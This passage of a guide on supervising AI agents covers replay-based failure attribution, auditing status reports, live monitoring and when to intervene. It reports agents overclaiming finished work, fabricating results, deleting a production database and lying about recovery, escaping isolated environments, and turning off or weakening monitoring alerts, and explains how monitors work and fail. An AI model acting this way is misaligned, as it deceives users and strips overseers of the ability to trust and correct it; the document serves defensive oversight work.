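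Even an apparently perfect copy can behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. With a 5% failure rate, 9 of the restored copies diverged from the original run, and with a 20% rate, 20 did. The copies lacked the original's position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed, and restoring it removed every difference. Several copies of the same state agreed with each other, so only a comparison with the original run could reveal the fault. None of the differences changed the final result in this test, which used a fixed program in place of a language model.

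### Why one replay is not enough

A language model samples its actions, so it may succeed on a second attempt even if the operator changes nothing. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of success from a certain point. If the operator corrects an irrelevant step there and replays the run three times, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66%. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step for which some replacement leads to success. With enough attempts, an early step that didn't cause the failure could easily meet that definition.

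The operator therefore needs to replay the original and the changed version many times and compare their success rates. If a correction raises the rate from 30% to 60%, about 40 replays of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ten replays of each would usually be enough to detect a rise from zero to 60%. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) compares whole distributions of outcomes in this way, although its tests used only artificial examples with known causes.

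Shen and colleagues applied the same idea to every part of a run. Let $V_t$ be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the record up to step $t$, within the steps it has left. The loss at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = V_{t-1} - V_t.$$

Restarting just before a step lets the agent choose that step again, while restarting just after it keeps the original choice, so the difference in success rate measures the effect of that choice. In a failed run, the losses add up to $V_0$, the agent's chance of success at the start. For example, an agent repairing a fault in the plotting library Matplotlib ran a file search at step 6 that led it to the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before the search and in none of 32 from after it.

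The researchers restarted 47 failed runs by one coding agent, an average of 331 times per run, to measure how the chance of success changed during each run. The largest drop usually came early, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. They also asked four OpenAI models to read the logs and mark the first mistake. The models marked 162 steps, but the measured chance of success did not fall at 107 of them (66%). The two newest models also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

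Only 7 of the models' 188 answers matched the step with the largest loss, but this figure exaggerates how badly they did, because even the full set of restarts identified that step exactly only 28% of the time in simulations based on the measured runs. The finding that most of the named steps caused no loss is better supported, though comparisons with as few as 16 restarts on each side of a step could have missed small losses.

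For most operators, 331 restarts per failure would be too many. Reading the log or tracing the data first, then replaying only the steps most likely to be at fault, needs fewer restarts. Chen and colleagues tried a simple version of this, which raised exact-step accuracy from 30% to 33%. Replay can also produce training data. *AgenTracer* used replays and deliberately inserted errors to train a small model, which did better on Who&When than much larger models of 2025.

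### Disputed steps and failures with several causes

Accuracy scores also depend on the human labels, and people often disagree about the exact step. Before the annotators for Chen and colleagues discussed their answers, their agreement beyond chance was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the type of failure can be higher, and *Verifying the Verifiers* reports 0.93 on a similar scale for software tasks. An operator can therefore trust a count of failures caused by misread tool results more than a list of the exact steps.

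Some disagreements about which step went wrong come from how that step is defined. Barke and colleagues describe a Who&When run in which the original annotators blamed a problem with web browsing. The lead agent recovered from that problem by switching to a file-reading agent, and the run became unrecoverable only when the lead agent later made up a file path. If labels include errors that the agent corrected by itself, the operator will look for the failure at the wrong step.

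Other runs fail for more than one reason. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in their 44 web and file runs, and 68% of those runs had at least two. Suppose the revenue agent misreads March's figure at step 5 and counts a loan as income at step 20. Correcting either error alone still leaves the total wrong, so no single step meets the usual definition of where a run went wrong.

One way to divide the responsibility is by Shapley value, which *Causal Agent Replay* estimates. An error's Shapley value is the amount that correcting it adds to the chance of success, averaged over every order in which the operator could correct the errors. If the agent succeeds only when steps 5 and 20 are both corrected, correcting step 5 adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its share is one half, as is step 20's. Ten suspected errors give 1,024 combinations of corrections, each of which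 needs repeated replays, so in practice an operator would have to test only a sample of the combinations.

The chance of success can also fall gradually. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. If the chance of success falls from 60% to 50%, 10% and then zero, the middle step accounts for two thirds of the loss, so the failure is a cliff. If it falls by 15 percentage points at each of four steps, each step accounts for only a quarter of the loss, so the failure is erosion. Of the 47 failures, 30 were erosion. For such a run, an operator can report a point of no return instead of a single cause. Shen and colleagues define this as the first step from which, at every later point they measured, they can be 95% confident that the agent's chance of success is below 15%. All 47 runs had such a step, typically about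 six steps after the largest loss.

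## Requesting status reports and checking them

Operators rarely trace a failure step by step unless something looks wrong, and they often judge that from the agent's status report alone. An agent may write only a sentence such as "Bug fixed, all tests pass", but the operator can ask for more when assigning the task. Suppose an agent has repaired the counting function in a project with 214 tests. A useful report would have six parts:

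| Part | Example | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | Changed the counting rule in count.py | Logged edits and a comparison of the files |
| Evidence | Last full test run: 211 passed, 3 skipped | The test output and its time |
| Departures from the plan | Did not look for other uses of the function | The declared plan and the logged actions |
| Open problems | Edited count.py again after that test run | The order of edits and test runs |
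| Next step | Run all the tests on the current version | Later log entries |
| Decision needed | May the agent use a paid service that the three skipped tests require? | The reason for each skip in the test output |

The evidence in a status report needs the most care. Yang and colleagues, who annotated the 435 coding reports mentioned earlier, recommend that agents state, for each claim of success, which version it applies to, under what conditions it was checked, what record supports it and what remains unchecked. In one of their cases, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin in isolation, with a simulated client, and reported that it should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it in the real program. An accurate report would have described the simulated test and listed start-up in the real program as unchecked. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether reports in this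 form lead to better decisions.

### The transparency model and its experiments

Research on what supervisors need to know began long before language-model agents. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, published in 2014, divides the information an agent displays into three matching levels:

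- **Level 1** is what the agent is doing, such as "editing count.py".
- **Level 2** is why, such as "the function never compares the numbers of even and odd digits".
- **Level 3** is what the agent expects and how sure it is, such as "the failing test should pass, but another function uses this one and may change".

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) tested the effect of showing more of this information. Participants commanded several unmanned vehicles while an agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

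More trust is useful only if the agent deserves it. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two further studies in which trust rose with transparency but stopped rising when the display included the agent's uncertainty. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants rerouted a convoy of three vehicles with an agent's help. When they had information only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasoning made them less likely to accept its suggestions uncritically. Adding ambiguous information brought the uncritical acceptance back and worsened performance. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference.

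*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments with between 10 and 176 participants each. Transparency helped on the whole, and only two experiments found that it increased workload. The results on situation awareness were mixed. In one experiment, nuclear control room operators understood the situation better when the automation reported which equipment had failed and why. A similar experiment that left out the reason found no improvement. Operators given separate screens showing what a plant-wide agent was doing noticed fewer irregularities in the plant itself.

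These findings support including reasons and expectations in a progress report. They are weaker evidence about reports on finished work, because participants in the 17 experiments judged proposals, supervised automation or watched it operate. Twelve of the experiments also used people with no expertise in the task.

### People supervising language-model agents

Recent studies have tested whether people notice when a language-model agent's finished work is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. One task in the first study was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three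 participants noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of completed runs. Participants recognized the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its process, 52% with a text summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The three designs were tested on different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. For the third study, the researchers built a new interface based on the list. It helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right.

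Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This suggests that a fluent summary can reduce scrutiny because readers check whether the account makes sense, which is much easier than checking whether it is true. A summary also includes only selected evidence. One participant pointed out that people can check only the path the agent took, not the sources it ignored.

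Passing tests can reassure people in the same way. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed just 28 of 71 such defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

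Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Seeing the results of their first three tasks may have helped, though practice could explain some of the rise. Skill also seems to matter, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. These groups were small, with only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

Involving users earlier does not reliably solve the problem either. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) let users take part in both planning and carrying out everyday tasks, and found that their oversight did not consistently improve the results.

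### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that when he pressed it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* adds that the agent had invented 4,000 users and misreported test results.

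The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database. He recovered the data anyway, and Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The false statement made the agent's work look worse than it was, so an operator should check bad news as well as good before acting on it.

SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and offered a refund. The company separated development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases protects production data even if the agent's reports are false. It is less certain why the agent deleted the database, because "panicked" is only the agent's own explanation, written after the event.

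### How often agents misstate their work

Researchers have since measured how common such reports are in several kinds of work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review every file in a collection, for example to audit a billing service for security problems. They compared each report with the log. The standard was lenient, since a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else.

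| Model | Runs that left a file unread | Of those, claimed a complete review | Of those, did not mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% |

Agents therefore gave a misleading report in 55% of all runs. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. These rates do not apply to all work, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after simpler ones failed to produce misleading reports reliably.

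Delegating to subagents made reviews more complete but did not make the reports on them more honest. When the instructions required the main agent to use subagents, 83% to 100% of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. They also note that Anthropic scores false claims of completion in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI, in its card for GPT-5.6, lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

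In ordinary coding sessions, the most common fault in agents' reports is that the agent did the work but overstated what it achieved. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent's work had achieved, and 13% misreported an action, a quantity or the result of a check. One agent cut a code checker's output down to a line showing that 236 files had been checked, then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. The sample includes only problems that users noticed, so errors that are harder to spot may be more common than these percentages suggest.

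Invented results are a particular problem in automated research. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. The paper also describes agents that ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result, with little or no mention that they had selected it. Every number in such a report can match the log, so an operator also has to count the runs the agent did not report.

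Some false reports are deliberate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 cases, the agent exceeded its task and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively erased evidence from its logs, so ordinary log checks could have caught all of them. Such checks will not always work, because agents falsified parts of their own transcripts in the July 2026 incident mentioned earlier.

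### An audit, claim by claim

Suppose the agent with the 214 tests leaves out most of the six parts and reports only, "Bug fixed, all 214 tests pass." The end of the log contains these steps:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Edit count.py | File changed |
| 38 | Run all tests | 211 passed, 3 skipped, 0 failed |
| 41 | Edit count.py | File changed |
| 42 | Send the status report | Run ends |

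The operator first splits the sentence into claims that could be true or false independently, then looks for the record that would settle each one:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the program | Supported | Two logged edits |
| The project has 214 tests | Supported | 211 + 3 = 214 |
| All 214 tests passed | Contradicted | Three of them did not run at step 38, and there was no later test run |
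| The current version passes the tests | Without evidence | No test ran after the edit at step 41 |
| The bug is fixed | Without evidence | No check of the current version |

The last two claims may well be true. The edit at step 41 might have changed only a comment, or it might have broken the function. Yang and colleagues found the same fault in a real session, where an agent released a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for an older version.

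The operator can settle the fourth claim by running the tests again on the current files. If 211 pass and three are skipped, the current version passes every test that ran, although the agent had no basis for the claim when it made it. The skipped tests need a separate check. If they ran before the agent's first edit, the agent may have disabled them. If one of them is the test for the original bug, a run with no failures is not evidence that the bug is fixed.

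A test run with 214 passes would still not prove that the program does what its users need. For a benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made 500 changes to the documented behaviour of software projects, and each project's existing tests still passed. The operator therefore also has to compare the edit with the specification, at least for work about to go live.

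### When to ask for a report

An operator can request reports at fixed intervals, at milestones or when something exceptional happens. Few published studies compare these schedules directly, so the choice depends mostly on the resources each one uses and on how people behave.

Requesting reports at fixed intervals limits how long a problem can go unreported, and a missing report is a warning. But an operator with 40 two-hour runs a day who requests a report every 15 minutes will receive 320 reports a day, which take 16 hours to read at three minutes each. Many would describe half-finished work with nothing yet to check.

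Requesting a report at each of three milestones per run would reduce this to 120 reports and six hours. For a repair, the milestones might be reproducing the bug, changing the program and passing the full set of tests. Each produces a result that the operator can compare with the log. But an agent that gets stuck may never reach its next milestone, so the operator should also set a maximum time between reports.

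Exception reports need the least reading, but they depend on the agent recognising a problem and admitting it. In the file reviews, agents disclosed a gap in only 20% of the runs that had one. The operator can set automatic alerts for exceptions that a program can detect in the log, such as an edit to a test file, and should not rely on the agent to report these. The agent's own exception reports are most useful for questions that only a person can answer, such as whether it may spend money.

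Many participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent working and return later, and some preferred to receive its questions together, which is a reason to group questions that can wait. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that waits for an agent are often brief and unpredictable, but most oversight tools assume that the user has time to inspect things carefully. A report that arrives during such a wait should start with the decision the agent needs from the user.

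Warnings may also lose their effect quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it only weakly suggests that a warning should be given with the work it concerns.

### Reports from the agent or from the log

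Another program can write the report instead of the agent. The simplest kind follows fixed rules to list the changed files, the commands that failed, and the time and result of the last test run. For the audit above, it would print "211 passed, 3 skipped; count.py changed since". The agent's arguments can't make this report more favorable, but the program also can't explain why the agent changed its plan or judge whether the work meets the request.

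A language model can read the log and attempt that judgement. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each with the log. On 409 real reports, it caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were faulty. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were faulty. The researchers scored the detector against their own annotations, so any mistake they shared with it would not count as an error.

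Finding what a report leaves out is harder. Sun and colleagues took 100 real coding sessions, cut each log just before the user objected, and asked eight models to identify the decision that prompted the objection. With the plain log, the models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1. Organising the log into a graph of linked actions and evidence raised the scores of seven models, but the best score was still 0.52. An operator who reads only a summary of the log could therefore miss many decisions that matter.

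*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) makes such a summary easier to check. The system copies the session into records by fixed rules. A language model then groups the records and links each claim to the actions, files and checks that seem to support it. A reviewer could start at the claim "all 214 tests pass", follow the link to the test run at step 38 and see the three skipped tests. Kim and colleagues stress that the groups and links are an interpretation, which the records do not depend on. They demonstrated the system on two sessions, too few to show how often its links are correct.

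The agent's own report is still useful because it may contain reasons and doubts that are missing from the log, especially when the provider withholds the chain of thought. For most work, a report works best when a fixed program fills in the work done and the evidence, and the agent explains its departures from the plan, open problems, next step and the decisions it needs. A second model can then check the agent's text against the log. All three depend on the same log, so if the harness failed to record the edit at step 41, even the fixed program would wrongly present the test results as current.

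## Monitoring runs in progress and deciding when to intervene

By the time a status report arrives, the agent may already have deleted the file or sent the email. To step in earlier, an operator needs a monitor, which is a program, often another language model, that reads runs and flags those needing attention. Live monitoring has five stages:

1. The operator selects the evidence that the monitor will receive, such as the latest tool call, the last five steps or the whole run.
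2. The monitor scores this evidence for how likely it is that something is wrong.
3. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alert.
4. A person, or a slower and more thorough program, reviews the alert.
5. The reviewer lets the run continue, or pauses it to correct the agent or end the run.

Suppose a coding agent is about to edit a test file. A monitor that receives only this tool call has no record of the user asking for the change thirty steps earlier, so it raises a false alarm. The operator also has to decide whether the agent keeps working while someone reviews the alert. The review may come too late if the agent continues, but pausing the agent delays its work with every false alarm.

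OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company stopped relying on checks of single actions. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, staff saw it take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it happens. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

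OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating is too lenient for at least one case, in which the model ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine and did no damage only because the command timed out.

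### Rules, learned detectors and language models

Operators can choose among three main kinds of monitor, which differ in speed, cost and what they can recognise:

| Monitor | Typical delay | Cost | What it can recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Milliseconds, so a rule can block an action before it runs | Almost nothing per run, but someone has to write and update the rules | Actions that someone foresaw, such as an edit to a test file |
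| Learned anomaly detector | Under a second, though it may need several steps before a pattern shows | Little per run, but it needs many past runs for training, and new ones when the agent changes | Runs that differ from past ones, whatever the reason |
| Language model | Seconds to minutes | The highest per run, because the model has to read the record | Whether an action fits the instructions, including cases that nobody foresaw |

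A rule against editing tests would catch a changed expected value but not special-casing. An anomaly detector might miss both if agents often took these shortcuts in the runs it was trained on. It might also flag an honest agent that uses an unfamiliar tool. A language model can compare the edit with the specification and recognise both shortcuts if the log contains the text of the edit.

The compute a language-model monitor uses depends on how often it reads the record. In a run of 50 equally long steps, a monitor that rereads the whole record after every step reads 25.5 times as much text as one that reads the finished run once. Reading only the newest steps takes less compute, but the monitor then loses the context that OpenAI's whole-run monitor was meant to provide.

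Few published tests compare these types on the same runs. Duan and colleagues compared them on a related task, predicting from up to five recent steps whether an agent would recover from an error by itself. They tested an adapted version of PrefixGuard, a small network trained on past runs, and a language model prompted for a prediction. On a score that averages performance on recovered and unrecovered errors, the trained network got 48% to 59%, depending on the agent, and the language model got 62% to 73%. Combining trained predictors with the language model's output worked best, at 73% to 74%. The training set had only 559 errors, so a trained detector might do better with far more data.

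### Duties left undone

A monitor can detect a forbidden action as soon as the agent requests it. A neglected duty is harder to detect because, for most of the run, the agent still has time to perform it. In one invented training task from *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, an agent restores invoices from an encrypted backup. It has to write a readable copy to disk and needs that copy until the last stage of the recovery. It must delete the copy before finishing, because other jobs on the same machine could read the customers' financial records. An alert when the copy appears would be a false alarm, because the agent has done nothing wrong unless it finishes without deleting the copy.

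Such omissions seem to be common. The same paper examined runs by two models on a benchmark for secure coding, counting only runs in which the program worked. With GLM-5.3, the agent left a safety duty undone in 57% of these runs and took a forbidden action in 30%. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the figures were 46% and 34%. A language model assigned these labels, so they are approximate. In one run, the agent added a "Remember me" option to a backup program's login page and stopped when the tests passed. It had not written the check that rejects expired sessions, so an old login cookie would keep working.

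Language models are still poor at finding these gaps. Experts listed every duty the agent had neglected in each of 240 finished runs. The best of 14 existing models found 49% of these duties. No model got the complete list right in more than 10% of runs, even though the correct list was empty for half of the runs. Models did worse when a duty arose early in the run or when several were open at once. A model trained for this task found 58% of the duties and got the list exactly right in 22% of runs.

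A fixed rule is more dependable for duties that the operator can foresee. For example, when an agent creates a readable copy of protected data, the harness can add deleting that copy to a list of open duties and keep the run open until the list is empty. The rule can also set a deadline for urgent duties.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful runs are rare. Let $b$ be the share of runs that are harmful, $d$ the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. The chance that an alert is real is

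$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

Suppose an operator has one million runs, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the false-alarm rate makes the following difference:

| | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 90 | 90 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | 100 |
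| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 47% |
| Time to review them all | 1,682 hours | 32 hours |

In both cases the monitor misses ten harmful runs. But with a false-alarm rate of 1%, reviewing the alerts would take one person most of a year.

The result also depends on what the operator is looking for. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them and severe cases of evading oversight in about another 2%. At a base rate of 2%, even the monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would be right in 65% of its alerts, but it would raise about 27,800 alerts per million runs, which would take over 4,600 hours to review. For problems this common, an operator might do better to change the instructions or the harness than to review every case.

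Operators can reduce false alarms by using monitors in sequence. Suppose a first check that uses little compute catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would send about 50,000 of the million runs to a language model. If the language model then catches 95% of the harmful runs it receives and wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless ones, together they catch 90% of harmful runs with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The real rate would probably be higher, because the language model may be more likely to flag harmless runs that the first check also flagged.

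OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this kind with four layers. According to the news site Diario TI, in *OpenAI* (2026), they work as follows:

- Small classifiers read the agent's activations. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the price of many false alarms.
- A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, its chain of thought and its tool use.
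- An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment.
- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI is still testing whether the classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the language model a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag. In the example above, this would add about 47,500 runs and 95 false alerts, with only a 23% chance of including any of the five harmful runs that the first layer missed. Over many millions of runs, however, such a sample would give an estimate of how many harmful runs the first layer misses.

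Operators who can't read activations can use rules or a small language model as the first layer of monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed to check its models' outputs from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on every output and a more intensive analysis only on the outputs that check flagged.

### What OpenAI has found in its own agents' runs

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. The monitor reviewed runs within 30 minutes and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, which is at most one for every 10,000 runs. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours, so monitoring on this scale is practical for a large company. The figures do not show how many harmful runs the monitor missed.

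OpenAI expanded the system after a July incident that began in evaluations where these monitors were not running. Diario TI reports that the system now covers all internal Codex traffic, and every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. The company also replayed the July incident with the new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their isolated environment. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI had expanded the system in response to the July incident.

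That month the company also started publishing individual cases. In OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, misalignment covers unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually those involving other companies, take longer. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

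In the first six reports, models concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to public websites, and exchanged messages between training environments that were meant to be separate. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI does not regard these cases as a measure of how often its models misbehave. OpenAI did publish rates for one behaviour, in which agents wrote instructions to hide errors or other misbehaviour into the summaries they made for themselves during compaction. It detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra's training.

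Some of these cases went unnoticed for weeks. OpenAI took ten days to discover a case from 15 May and 22 days to discover one from 18 July. Such late discoveries can help improve the next model or monitor, but they come long after anyone could have intervened in the run.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). In one case the company has since described, a user had told the agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security notifications. An operator should therefore keep the monitor and its alerts, like the log, under an account that the agent can't change.

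### METR's 44 incidents

The conclusion that ordinary checks could have caught all 44 incidents in METR's catalogue is encouraging, but it assumes that somebody applies those checks. The way METR collected the incidents also limits how much the conclusion proves. METR picked 18 of them from more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests of models' abilities because they seemed the most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on three of its models. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

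The catalogue therefore includes only incidents that somebody had already noticed, so it is not surprising that monitoring could have caught them all. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. It also made its statement about monitoring before July 2026, when the incident at OpenAI began where nobody had applied the monitors.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls for independent evaluators to test six claims inside AI companies. The first is that monitors are running everywhere. Two others are that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted, which matters because companies often build them from their own internal models. An operator can check the first claim without any judgement about models by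 comparing the list of runs that started with the list of runs that a monitor read.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

Not every real error calls for intervention. Duan and colleagues studied 1,259 runs by agents that used websites, office programs and other desktop software. Two language models independently marked the errors in each run, and three researchers checked every mark. They found 1,403 errors, such as typing a departure city into the browser's address bar, and recorded whether the agent later corrected each one without help.

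| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Corrected by the agent | 55% | 33% |
| Median steps to correct | 2 | 3 |
| Longest correction | 78 steps | 48 steps |

If an operator had interrupted at every error in the desktop tasks, most of the interruptions would therefore have come when the agent was about to correct itself. Ending the run at each error would have been worse, because the agent completed the task in 60% of the runs where it corrected all its errors. It completed 21% of the runs where it corrected none and 18% of those where it corrected only some, so partial correction did not help. Task difficulty may explain part of the gap, since an agent is more likely both to correct its errors and to complete the task when the task is easy.

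The study also gives some guidance on which agents and errors to leave alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66% of its errors on desktop tasks, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46%. After an agent had corrected one error, it corrected 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of those of a different type.

Predicting whether an agent will correct a particular error is harder. If an operator had intervened whenever Duan and colleagues' best method predicted no recovery, close to 30% of the interventions would have been unnecessary. The operator would also have missed between 25% and 41% of the errors that the agent never corrected, depending on the model. The researchers did not intervene in any runs, so the study can't show whether intervening would have led to better results than waiting. The agents used models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may recover more often.

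### Weighing harm against interruption

An operator can combine these considerations in one rule. Let $p$ be the probability that something is wrong, $s$ the probability that the agent will correct it before it does harm, $H$ the cost of the harm that a pause would prevent, and $C$ the cost of the interruption, including the reviewer's time and the delay to the work. The operator should pause the run if

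$$p\,(1-s)\,H > C.$$

Suppose an interruption costs €20 and the agent has no chance of correcting the problem on its own. In the base-rate example, an alert from the monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 0.9% chance of being real, so a pause is worthwhile only if the possible harm exceeds about €2,240. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, that threshold falls to €42. The same weak alert can therefore justify pausing an agent with access to a live database, but not one drafting an internal memo.

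Suppose the monitor has correctly identified an ordinary error on a desktop task, which will cost €35 if nobody fixes it. The agent has a 55% chance of fixing it, so the expected cost of waiting is about €16, and the operator should wait. About half of all corrections on desktop tasks happen within two steps, so if two more steps pass without a correction, the chance that the agent will still fix the error falls to at most 38%. The expected cost of waiting is then about €22, and the operator should step in.

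Waiting makes sense only for errors that the agent can undo. An agent may notice that it has emailed a contract to the wrong customer, but it can't take the email back, so $s$ is effectively zero. Pausing after the email has gone prevents nothing, so $H$ is also zero. Such actions have to be checked before the harness carries out the request, usually by a fixed rule or a person's approval. When the agent has not yet done something it is required to do, the best time to apply the rule is just before the run ends or the deadline passes, because interrupting earlier would usually gain nothing.

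The numbers in the rule will be rough, but it is still useful because operators must estimate the possible harm for each kind of task to apply it. A single alert threshold for every agent would apply the same standard to the database and the memo. OpenAI made the first version of its whole-run monitor deliberately cautious, and has since tuned it from experience to interrupt less often without weakening the protection.

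### Who reviews alerts and who can stop a run

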